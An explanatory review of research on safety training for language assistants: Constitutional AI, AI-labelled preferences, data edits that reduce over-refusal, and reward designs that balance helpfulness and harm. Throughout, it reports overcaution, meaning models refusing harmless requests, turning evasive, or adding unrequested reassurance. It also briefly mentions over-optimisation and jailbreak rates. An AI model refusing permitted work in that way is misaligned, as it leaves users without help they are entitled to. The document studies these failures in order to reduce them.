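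In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to the wifi request. One might curtly refuse, and the other might explain the problem and suggest asking the neighbour to share the connection. Another model, usually one with only pretraining, gets the two answers as options in a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 principles written for this stage. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

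The label is the probability $p$ that this feedback model gives to the first answer. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the preference model's scores for the two answers, the usual training loss becomes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss is smallest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p$ is 0.8, the preference model learns to score the first answer about 1.4 points higher. A worker's choice is equivalent to setting $p$ to 1, which keeps pushing the scores apart however close the two answers were. Bai and colleagues got much better results with these graded labels than when they rounded them to 0 or 1.

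Finally, the researchers trained a single preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as before.

### Less harmful at the same helpfulness

For comparison, Bai and colleagues trained a new helpful-only model and a new model that used human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same requests and settings. Workers then chatted with pairs of models and made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 saved versions of the models.

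The paper's main chart plots harmlessness against helpfulness for the 52B models. Those trained only on human labels show the familiar trade-off between the two. The models trained with AI harm labels were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. The researchers say this came without "a great cost" to helpfulness, which still allows for some loss.

The printed answers to a harmless question about the best career path for a woman show the improvement. The model trained on human harm labels over-refused, apologising and saying that it couldn't respond. The model trained on AI labels said that she should follow her interests, and mentioned engineering, medicine and law among the possibilities.

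The researchers also scored each model's harmfulness separately. They had trained a language model to predict how workers would rate the harm in a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 red-teaming prompts. The helpful-only model grew more harmful during training, while the models trained with AI or human harm labels grew less harmful. Training with human harm labels had made the model harmless but also evasive.

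Bai and colleagues trace the evasiveness to the old instructions, which told workers to judge harm alone and so favoured flat refusals. They add that having workers pick the more harmful answer may have contributed.

### What else had changed

The labeller wasn't the only difference between the two methods. The criterion changed as well, since three of the 16 principles for comparing answers also ask for helpfulness, and three warn against answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending. Human workers who had followed the same principles might have rejected the evasive answers too. (OpenAI later built a training method on scoring answers instead of requests, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025).)

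The answers being compared were also better. The feedback model chose between answers from a model that had already learned to explain its objections, whereas Anthropic's workers had mostly chosen between answers from its first and weakest assistant. There were about four times as many AI comparisons as there were human comparisons in the earlier harmlessness data, and the AI labels were graded probabilities. Reinforcement learning with AI labels also started from the model trained on revised answers, while the runs with human labels started from a plain pretrained model.

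The most serious problem is how people judged the results. In the earlier experiment, raters simply chose the more harmless answer. Here, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive answer when both were equally harmless. Suppose two equally safe models both give harmless answers to 60 of 100 red-teaming prompts, but one model's answers are evasive. If raters split their votes evenly across all 100 prompts, the models tie. Under the new instruction, the less evasive model wins all 60 and, with half of the other 40, gets 80% of the votes. That gives it a lead of about 240 Elo points in "harmlessness" with no difference in harm.

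Late in training, the harmlessness Elo of the model trained with human labels fell, even though its predicted harmfulness was falling too. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that raters penalised this under the new instruction. They think the instruction also explains why this model's lead over the helpful-only model was much smaller than in the earlier experiment. The raters came from a different company, which could have contributed.

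Preferring an explanation to a stock refusal is sensible, but it builds some helpfulness into the harmlessness score. The two axes of the main chart therefore overlap, and the size of the gap between the curves can't tell us how much of the trade-off the new labels removed. To separate the possible causes, the researchers would have needed several more runs:

| Missing run | What it would isolate |
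|---|---|
| Old human labels, starting from the model trained on revised answers | The effect of the starting model |
| AI labels for the old pairs of answers | The effect of the labeller and its principles |
| New human labels for the new pairs, using the same principles | Whether the labeller has to be an AI |
| All the models, judged under the old instruction | The effect of the change in rating |

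Some conclusions don't depend on these runs. An assistant can become less harmful without any human harm labels, since the predicted harm scores fell. It can also decline a harmful request without being evasive, as it does in the printed answers. So at least some of the lost helpfulness was an artefact of the earlier training as a whole. The experiment doesn't establish that an AI labels harm better than people do.

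### Changing the labeller alone

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google came closest to doing the second missing run. They took Anthropic's published pairs of answers and had a large PaLM 2 model label them again. They then trained two small PaLM 2 assistants from the same starting model, one with the original human labels and the other with the AI labels.

Human evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI harm labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 64% before either. The gap was about the same after adjusting for answer length. Lee and colleagues trained separate assistants for helpfulness, and the two kinds of label worked about equally well. Evaluators preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to the starting model 63% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 64% of the time.

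The AI labels produced a safer assistant even though they matched only about 70% of the human choices on harm. *RLCD* (2023), which tested another way of generating preference data, reports a more extreme case. A preference model trained on AI labels matched people's judgements of harmlessness less often than chance, but the assistant trained with it was still reasonably good at avoiding harm. One explanation is that many of the human labels were wrong, which fits the poor quality of Anthropic's early data.

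Lee's result is good evidence about harm, but it doesn't settle whether making an assistant less harmful makes it less helpful, because the researchers didn't report how helpful the harmlessness-trained assistants were. The 12-point gain from AI labels could have come partly from more refusals.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, October 2026) does measure both kinds of refusal. Lyu and Rahmani trained Google's Gemma-4-12B on the same 443 pairs of answers with two sets of labels. For one set, a Llama model read the request and an answer and gave an overall verdict, such as "justified refusal". For the other, the same Llama model answered narrower questions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions and whether the answer was a refusal, and eight fixed rules turned its responses into a verdict. The two methods disagreed about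 which answer was better in 93 of the pairs.

| Gemma-4-12B | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% | 86.1% | 1.21 |
| Labels from overall verdicts | 45.6% | 84.8% | 1.14 |
| Labels from rules | 40.5% | 85.0% | 1.28 |

The figures for the trained models are averages over five runs, and the last column gives the result of the formula for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The rule-based labels reduced refusals of harmless prompts by 5.1 percentage points compared with the overall verdicts, with no detectable change on toxic prompts. Only the labels differed, so those 5.1 points of over-refusal were an artefact of the labels.

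Lyu and Rahmani call the comparison exploratory, and they planned it after seeing their main results. They had selected the pairs using an earlier version of the rule-based labels, which could have favoured that method. They also identified refusals by matching phrases, so they did not measure the quality or harmfulness of the answers. Both sets of labels came from an AI, so we don't know how new human labels would have done. Even with the better labels, the model refused two in five of these deliberately difficult harmless prompts.

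This doesn't mean that developers should also replace the human helpfulness labels. *HRLAIF* (2024) found that an AI labeller agreed with human labels 78% of the time on open-ended factual questions but did notably worse on some other kinds of request, mainly because it had trouble telling which answer was more helpful. Lee's helpfulness result points the other way, so whether AI can replace human helpfulness labels may depend on the labeller and the task.

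### Changing the constitution alone

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides the cleanest comparison of constitutions. It trained one model with a constitution that Anthropic had published and another with principles that American adults proposed and voted on. Both models had the same human helpfulness data, settings, number of training steps and random seed. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped.

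Raters found the models equally helpful, with Elo scores of 6 for the public constitution and 8 for Anthropic's, and margins of error of about 9. The models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics were also nearly identical. Their harm scores differed by 22 points, equivalent to a 53% win rate, which was only just statistically significant. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model was less harmful.

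The two models had almost the same average helpfulness but refused different questions. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to say whether the moon landing was faked, while the one trained on the public's constitution explained at length why the landing was real. But the public's model more often declined to give political opinions, probably because its principles stressed impartiality. The two models can therefore frustrate different users.

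The number of principles seems to matter less than one might expect. Bai and colleagues found that varying it had no significant effect on harmlessness scores, although they thought more principles produced more varied answers. *C3AI* (2025) reports building an effective constitution from 15 of the 58 original principles.

The content of the principles can matter a good deal for safety. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) used critique and revision with three constitutions: a general list like Anthropic's, one based on Aristotle's account of virtue, and one requiring the model to be subordinate to human authority. All three tended to make models less willing to help with crime, harassment or weapons, but the subordinate constitution had the smallest effect. Del Pinal and colleagues argue that an assistant built to obey people is easier for a malicious person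 to use. This is the old conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but here the constitution requires the obedience. However, we can't tell from a better safety score whether the virtuous model also refused more harmless requests.

### Where a trade-off remained

Constitutional AI reduced the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness but did not remove it. In one version, Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason step by step before choosing an answer. The resulting assistant was slightly more harmless but seemed slightly less helpful, which looks like another point on the same trade-off curve.

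The written reasoning usually ended in a clear choice of one reply, so the labels were close to 0 or 1, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme replies. The researchers limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula above, this reduces the target score gap to at most 0.4 points. It also weakens each harmlessness comparison relative to the human helpfulness comparisons, so the form of a label can change the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

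Training for too long made some assistants too harsh with people who made harmful requests, while others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their replies. This resembles the earlier assistant's habit of recommending therapy, so over-optimisation can happen with AI labels too. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

The human helpfulness labels also turned out to be doing a good deal of the work. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether a model could learn to behave well from little more than the idea of doing what is best for humanity. They trained three 175B assistants from the same partly trained helpful-only model, with the same requests:

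| Harmlessness labels | Human helpfulness labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 97,706, from the 2022 principles | 97,706 | Became more helpful and more harmless |
| 97,706, from "good for humanity" principles | 97,706 | As helpful as the first, nearly as harmless |
| 97,706, from "good for humanity" principles | None | Became steadily less helpful |

When Kundu and colleagues included human helpfulness labels, the loss of helpfulness disappeared, so the general principle alone didn't cause it. Without those labels, the assistant began to turn evasive after about 250 training steps, telling users to consult human experts. AI harm labels can therefore produce the same evasiveness as human ones did if training doesn't also reward helpfulness.

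This study also confirms how much the rating instructions matter, because the choice of measure reversed the ranking. The evasive assistant was the least harmful of the three on the 0-to-4 score, which doesn't penalise evasiveness. Raters told to penalise it gave the same assistant a lower harmlessness score late in training.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025), a small replication, found a similar loss. It applied critique and revision to Llama 3-8B, then trained the model with DPO on 5,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. Successful attacks fell from 71% to 42%, while the average score on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46. The score fell because both training stages used only harmful requests and so didn't teach the model to be helpful with ordinary ones.

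Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions, but the model's answers had also begun to degrade. Some ended with the same cheerful goodbye repeated over and over, because many of the revised answers used in training contained strings of emojis. The model's score fell by only 0.2 points on the first turn of a conversation and by a full point on the second. A model with this fault would do badly on follow-up questions even if it had not learned to refuse anything, so at least some of the loss probably came from flawed training examples.

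## Changing the refusal examples a model learns from

Zhang's model copied strings of emojis because its training examples contained them. A model can pick up a bad rule in the same way, though the rule is harder to notice. Suppose every request a model learns to refuse contains a word like "kill" or "steal", and none of the requests it learns to answer does. The model can then fit all its training data by refusing any request that contains one of those words, without learning anything about harm.

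### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Suppose a model has learned to refuse "How can I kill my neighbour?" and to answer "How can I bake bread?" Both questions contain "How can I", so those words don't help to predict a refusal. "Kill", "neighbour" and the intention to murder someone all predict it perfectly, and these examples give the model no reason to rely on the intention rather than on either word. If it relies on "kill", it will also refuse the XSTest question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. Adding an answered request about killing weeds to the training data would rule out "kill" as the predictor, and adding one about thanking a neighbour would rule out "neighbour".

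In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested whether models tie refusals to single words. They took 256 harmful requests and chose five keywords: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. For each version of the training data, they picked one keyword, and only the responses to requests containing it (about 51) opened with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". The other responses explained what was wrong with the request. The researchers then asked each trained model 50 harmless questions per keyword.

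When the refusals were paired with "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of the harmless "shoot" questions, compared with 88% when no response contained a refusal. For "steal", the figure fell from 64% to 52%. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but the effect is less clear because it also fell to 42% when the refusals were paired with any other keyword. With 50 questions per keyword, a single result can easily be chance. But in all 20 combinations of four models and five keywords, the model answered the fewest harmless questions about a word, or tied for the fewest, when the refusals were paired with that word.

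Harmless phrases can become cues for refusal too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but safety training pairs them with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such phrases refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else, then tried the rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refuses anything.

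Before safety training, the model refused 4% of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when ordinary requests made up most of the training loss. That fell to 45% with looser rewordings, which dropped some of the original details. The closer a harmless request was to one the model had learned to refuse, the more likely the model was to refuse it.

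The mathematics is the same as for forgetting. A training step that makes a refusal of request $x$ more likely also changes the chance of refusing another request, $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\text{refuse}\mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{refuse}\mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{refuse}\mid x)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is again the step size and each $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient for one refusal. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning to refuse a murder plot also makes the model more likely to refuse the Python question.

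*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, measured a fuller version of this similarity for the first word of the response. Toxic prompts and prompts that merely seem toxic had similar gradients, and ordinary safety training did little to change that, so refusals of both rose together. Even for a question about how hurricanes form, the probability of a refusal reached about 10% during training, although the model kept answering such questions.

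The measurement is rough because it covers only 25 prompts of each kind. By this measure, the seemingly toxic prompts are also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts are to each other. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the short, uniform style of the XSTest prompts and have little to do with danger.

### The dose experiment of 2023

The usual starting point for this research is an experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). At the time, many open models had learned to follow instructions without any safety training. One such model, LLaMA-7B trained on the public instruction dataset Alpaca, gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions.

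Bianchi and colleagues added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary training examples. They took the harmful requests from Anthropic's red-teaming data and had GPT-3.5 write the responses, most of which were refusals. Adding about 3% safety examples made the model much safer, and 500 to 1,000 examples gave most of the benefit. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed, even with 2,000 safety examples. On BoolQ, a reading test, the score went from 77.2 to 77.1.

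Over-refusal did change, and with 2,000 safety examples the model refused more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B showed similar patterns on safety.

The experiment varied only the number of refusals in the training data, so it doesn't show that making a model safer has to make it refuse more harmless requests. The data contained few harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and Bianchi and colleagues suspected that this contributed to over-refusal. If they were right, a developer could reduce over-refusal by changing the kinds of examples in the data while keeping the same number of refusals.

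Another of their results suggests that learning from surface form can make a model less safe as well as less helpful. Models trained to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" were more likely to comply with unsafe instructions, such as a demand for a step-by-step guide, than models trained on instructions.

### Keeping the reasons without the refusal

Kim and Kim edited the responses in these 2023 examples. A typical response opens with a stock refusal and then explains why the request is dangerous or illegal. They trained base models, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety responses contained either both parts or only the explanation. The table gives the results with and without the refusal sentence. The harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100.

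| Model | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51% → 25% | 0% → 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% → 32% | 3% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% → 35% | 2% → 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50% → 25% | 2% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% → 21% | 2% → 3% |

Removing the refusal sentence from each safety example roughly halved over-refusal. The small models may have become slightly less safe, but greater leniency can't account for most of the change. By the signal-detection formula, if Llama-3.1-8B had only become more lenient, answering 6% of the harmful requests instead of 2%, it would still have refused about 41% of the XSTest prompts, but it refused 29%. On four sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the four small models did about equally well whether or not their training examples included the refusal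 sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B still refused 56% of the safe prompts when every safety response it learned from opened with "Thank you for asking!" and then gave the reasons, so the apology itself isn't the main cause. Using fifteen different wordings of the refusal lowered the figure to 45%, and moving the refusal to the end of the response lowered it to 40%. A fixed opening is probably so predictable that a single suspicious word is enough to trigger it, whereas an explanation has to depend on what the person asked for.

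Llama-3.1-8B also refused fewer safe prompts when the explanations named the act ("counterfeiting money is illegal") than when they were generic ("this kind of behavior is illegal"), at 20% compared with 34%. One sentence of explanation worked about as well as several.

Kim and Kim found the same effect without any training, by putting a few example conversations in the prompt. A model declined to help kill a Python process when the examples contained refusals, but explained the command when they contained only reasons.

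The researchers call the differences in general ability negligible. The differences averaged about a point or less, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 69 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with reasons alone and 76 with the refusals included. Other scores moved in both directions, so this gap may be noise from training on so few examples.

### Adding harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones

Another approach keeps the refusals and changes the harmless examples used alongside them. Xue and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B model on refusals plus either about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca examples or just 248 harmless requests built from the model's refusal triggers.

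| Share of requests | Before safety training | With 22,000 ordinary examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples did far better, but the comparison probably exaggerates their advantage. The comparison model refused 96% of school maths problems, which is surprising because it had just been trained on 22,000 ordinary requests. Bianchi and colleagues used nearly as many examples from the same source, and their models kept answering ordinary requests. Something else about this training set-up must have made the model refuse so widely.

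A fairer test within the study compares the matched requests with looser rewordings of them. The model refused 60% of everyday requests with the loosest rewordings and 21% with the close matches, so close matching removed about two thirds of the over-refusal. It also made the model slightly less safe, raising the share of harmful requests it answered from 4% to 8%.

Safety fell more with reinforcement learning, where matched examples cut the model's refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts from 98% to 57% but raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests it did not refuse from 8% to 25%. The paper describes refusals after supervised training as below their original level, but its figures show them at or above that level. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by keyword, so a response that explained the danger without apologising could count as harmful help.

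Lu and colleagues tried to get the model to separate seemingly toxic prompts from toxic ones before teaching it to refuse anything. They used 250 seemingly toxic prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic ones, without responses. Training pushed the two groups' internal representations apart at a middle layer and pulled those within each group together, while the later layers stayed frozen. By their analysis, this should make the two groups' gradients less similar. They then did ordinary safety training with 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals.

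The table compares this with ordinary safety training alone. The OR-Bench column covers 1,319 prompts, and the last column averages five sets of harmful requests.

| Model | OR-Bench prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% → 17% | 72% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 95% → 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% → 15% | 93% → 91% |

The improvement on XSTest was also large, but its prompts were part of the training. OR-Bench is better evidence because the models hadn't seen it.

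As a control, the researchers added the same XSTest prompts, with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data. Refusals of OR-Bench prompts fell only to 47% for Qwen2.5-7B and didn't fall at all for Llama-3-8B. This suggests that the contrastive method works better than adding examples, but it also used 500 additional toxic prompts and an extra stage of training. The 250 XSTest prompts were also a tiny share of the 21,000 training examples, so a larger share might have worked better.

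The gain came with some loss of ability. When another model compared the answers, it picked those from the contrastive versions of the two larger models only 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B also scored 5 points lower on one science test and 6 points lower on another. The researchers point out that the method does nothing to protect existing knowledge.

### Refusing part of a topic

All these experiments treat some requests as harmful and others as harmless for everybody, but a business may want to set its own boundary. In September 2026, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at the company Multiverse Computing considered, in *Safety for Whom?*, an assistant that should answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write political persuasion. Companies face this problem when they adapt a single model for several customers.

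They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 requests for political persuasion, paired with refusals the model had written when told to refuse. It then refused 85% of such requests, up from 9%. Unsafe responses on three general tests of harm fell from 26% to 0.1%, even though the training covered only politics. But the model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2%, so the gain in safety is weak evidence that it had learned to recognise harm.

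López-Ávila and colleagues then built pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmless and one for a persuasive argument. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other asks for an argument that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. They added about 5,000 of the harmless requests to a smaller set of about 32,000 refusals, and trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on the harmless requests. On 1,539 new pairs, the model refused 4% of the harmless requests, down from 33%, and 88% of the persuasive ones, down from 92%.

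The model had become better at telling the requests apart. If it had only become more lenient, it would still have refused the harmless request in about 25% of pairs. In a later comparison, similar pairs cut a DeepSeek model's refusals of harmless requests from 82% to 29%, with a 4-point fall on the persuasive side.

However, the improvement didn't extend beyond political topics. In that comparison, Qwen3-8B refused 13% of safe XSTest prompts both with and without the political pairs. A developer would therefore need matched examples for every subject where over-refusal matters.

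A different change reduced general over-refusal. The researchers replaced harmless answers written by another model with the target model's own answers, which they also checked for refusals. XSTest refusals fell from 15% to 5%, while unsafe responses rose modestly.

"Over-refusal" here also means departing from a particular company's policy. A newspaper columnist might have a good reason to criticise the border force. The researchers call the boundary a normative choice.

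### Why some over-refusal remains

Editing the examples typically removed around half of the over-refusal when the test prompts came from a different source than the training examples. It removed almost 90% in the political experiment, where the researchers had built the training and test pairs by the same method. The over-refusal that editing removed was an artefact of the examples. The rest could reflect faulty measurement, ambiguous requests or a real limit.

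Measurement accounts for some of the apparent over-refusal. Kim and Kim scored the same Llama-3.1-8B answers to safe XSTest prompts in several ways. Their strict judge, which counts evasive and heavily hedged answers as refusals, classified 29% of the answers as refusals, compared with 19% for a more lenient judge and 26% for human raters. The choice of judge can therefore change the measured refusal rate by 10 percentage points, but human raters still found many real refusals.

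Ambiguity can't explain many of the refusals on XSTest, where a request to kill a Python process has only one sensible meaning. But Lu and colleagues' example of a toxic prompt, "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?", could come from a manager who wants to fire someone. To find out how much ambiguity contributes, researchers could have several people label each refused prompt and see how often they disagree. Kim and Kim had people rate 550 responses, but not the requests, and each response had only one rater.

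A real limit is also unlikely to explain most of what remains. In Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison, Alibaba's own Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer than 1% of harmless OR-Bench prompts and almost never gave unsafe answers to the harmful ones. Some of the prompts in this section are harder, but models of this size can evidently do much better than they did after training on a few hundred or a few thousand edited examples. The small losses of safety, such as the 4 points in the political experiment, are what we would expect near a limit, but they could equally come from imperfect examples.

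Nearly all these models have between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial assistants. The exceptions are Kim and Kim's two models of about 70 billion. In those two, the stock refusals caused about as much over-refusal as in the small models, and removing them helped about as much.

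## Changing what training rewards

Better examples give an assistant a better starting point, but reinforcement learning then pushes it towards whatever earns the most reward. If a flat refusal scores as well as a careful explanation, training does not favour the explanation. Some researchers have therefore left the examples alone and changed how the reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness.

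### From one score to a limit on harm

The simplest reward is a single blended score, like the one Bai and colleagues used in 2022. A developer who wants to set the exchange rate between the two goals directly can instead train two models, one that scores helpfulness and one that scores harm. If $h(x,y)$ is the helpfulness of answer $y$ to request $x$, and $c(x,y)$ is its harm, the developer can reward a weighted sum:

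$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]$$

When $\lambda$ is 2, one point of harm cancels two points of helpfulness. But these scores have no natural unit, so it is hard to predict how safe an assistant trained with this weight will be.

A developer who knows how much harm is acceptable can set a limit, $d$, and ask for the most helpful assistant that respects it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

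Training algorithms can't easily obey a limit directly, so researchers convert it into a form called the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[h(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - d\big)$$

This method also uses the weight $\lambda$, but now the algorithm adjusts it. If the limit is 0.1 and the latest answers average 0.3, the algorithm keeps raising $\lambda$ until the average falls to the limit. If the answers are safer than the limit requires, it lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero.

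OpenAI's newest approach, safe-completion training, scores how much safe help an answer contains, regardless of the request. An assistant can then earn reward for partly answering a request that it would otherwise have had to fulfil or refuse.

### Why weights and limits lead to the same frontier

In principle, a limit can't produce a better trade-off than a weight, because both methods choose from the same set of assistants.

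Any two assistants can be combined into a third that flips a fair coin before each request to decide which of them answers. Its expected helpfulness and expected harm are both halfway between theirs, and a biased coin gives any other point on the straight line between them. This works because expected reward is linear in the policy (the probabilities that an assistant gives to its answers), a property that Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. The attainable pairs of scores therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points, so its frontier can be straight or bulge outwards but can't curve inwards.

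Suppose a developer finds the best assistant for some weight $\lambda$, and its average harm is 0.1. No other assistant with harm of 0.1 or less can be more helpful, because it would have a higher weighted sum. The same assistant is therefore the best under a harm limit of 0.1. Conversely, the best assistant under a harm limit is also the best for some weight, because at any point on a frontier without dents we can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weight. The argument still holds with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because a mixture of two assistants never has a larger penalty than the average of their penalties.

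Takakura and colleagues give an example of two conflicting rewards. An answer is a number $y$ between 0 and 1, and its rewards are $1-y^2$ and $1-(1-y)^2$. We can read $y$ as the amount of detail in an answer to a risky question, the first reward as harmlessness and the second as helpfulness. An answer with no detail scores 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, and a fully detailed answer scores the reverse.

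| What the developer asks for | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Best weighted sum, with 0.7 on harmlessness and 0.3 on helpfulness | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Most helpfulness, with harmlessness of at least 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| The same limit, but only full answers or refusals allowed | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The weight and the limit both give $y = 0.3$. An assistant that can only answer fully or refuse has to refuse 91% of the time to be equally harmless, which makes it less than a fifth as helpful.

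The choice between a weight and a limit still matters because, where the frontier is straight, the same weight makes every point on it equally good, and only a limit can select a particular point. Real training doesn't search all possible policies, and it may stop well short of the frontier. So if a new method produces a better trade-off than an old one, it must have used better scores, come closer to the best assistant for those scores, or allowed the assistant a wider choice of answers.

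### Four methods from 2023 and 2024

For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta trained separate preference models for helpfulness and safety. The safety score replaced the helpfulness score whenever a request looked risky or an answer scored below 0.15 for safety. As the researchers added safety data, average helpfulness stayed about the same, but false refusals on a set of deliberately borderline prompts rose from 15% to 27%. The replacement rule may have contributed, since a more helpful answer to a risky-looking request did not receive a higher score for its helpfulness.

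Dai, Pan and colleagues, in *Safe RLHF* (2023), set a limit on harm. This required a harm score with a meaningful zero, which ordinary preference scores lack because they only compare answers with each other. They therefore had people label each answer safe or unsafe as well as compare answers, and trained the harm model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. However, it started as Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, so it had plenty of room to improve on both goals before having to trade one for the other. The method adjusts the weight on harm during training, and this worked better than a range of fixed weights. Fixed weights can in principle reach the same best trade-offs, so the advantage probably came from better optimisation.

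In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI split a safety policy into short statements that another language model could check, such as whether a refusal was judgemental, and added the results to the helpfulness reward. On a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding over-refusal, their model scored 97.1 out of 100, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback about safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes these rewards as the method OpenAI developed to trade off helpfulness and safety in GPT-4.

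Later in 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a reasoning model to consult a written safety policy in its chain of thought. A model with the policy in its prompt writes the training examples. The new model learns from these examples with the policy removed, so it has to recall the rules itself. OpenAI trained its reasoning models o1 and o3 this way. Human reviewers later judged 85% of o3's answers to requests about illicit behaviour to be safe. But deliberative alignment still had the model choose between complying and refusing, so better reasoning about the policy didn't give it other ways to respond.

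### Preference vectors and too much harmlessness

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoided a combined reward altogether. They used DPO to train four versions of a model: one more helpful, one less helpful, one more harmless and one more harmful. To get the two bad versions, they simply swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then added the differences between the versions' weights to the original model:

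$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{1}\,(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}) + \eta_{2}\,(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}})$$

Each difference is a preference vector. A developer can change $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ after training, so four training runs produce a series of assistants.

Liang and colleagues compared this with four other methods, all trained on the same public dataset. Two of them, Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, use reinforcement learning. Reward Soup also averages the weights of a helpful model and a harmless one. The other two are versions of DPO, one of which always ranks a safe answer above an unsafe one. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 and judged to what extent each model refused 817 ordinary questions.

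| Method | Refusal of ordinary questions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21% | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Reward Soup | 19% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Preference vectors | 10% | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| DPO, safe answers first | 7% | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| BFPO (DPO with a joint ranking) | 7% | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Models trained with preference vectors refused needlessly half as often as those trained with the two reinforcement learning methods, but were also slightly less harmless. Both DPO baselines refused needlessly even less often and were much less harmless. Based on these figures alone, all of the methods could lie on a single trade-off curve between harmlessness and needless refusal.

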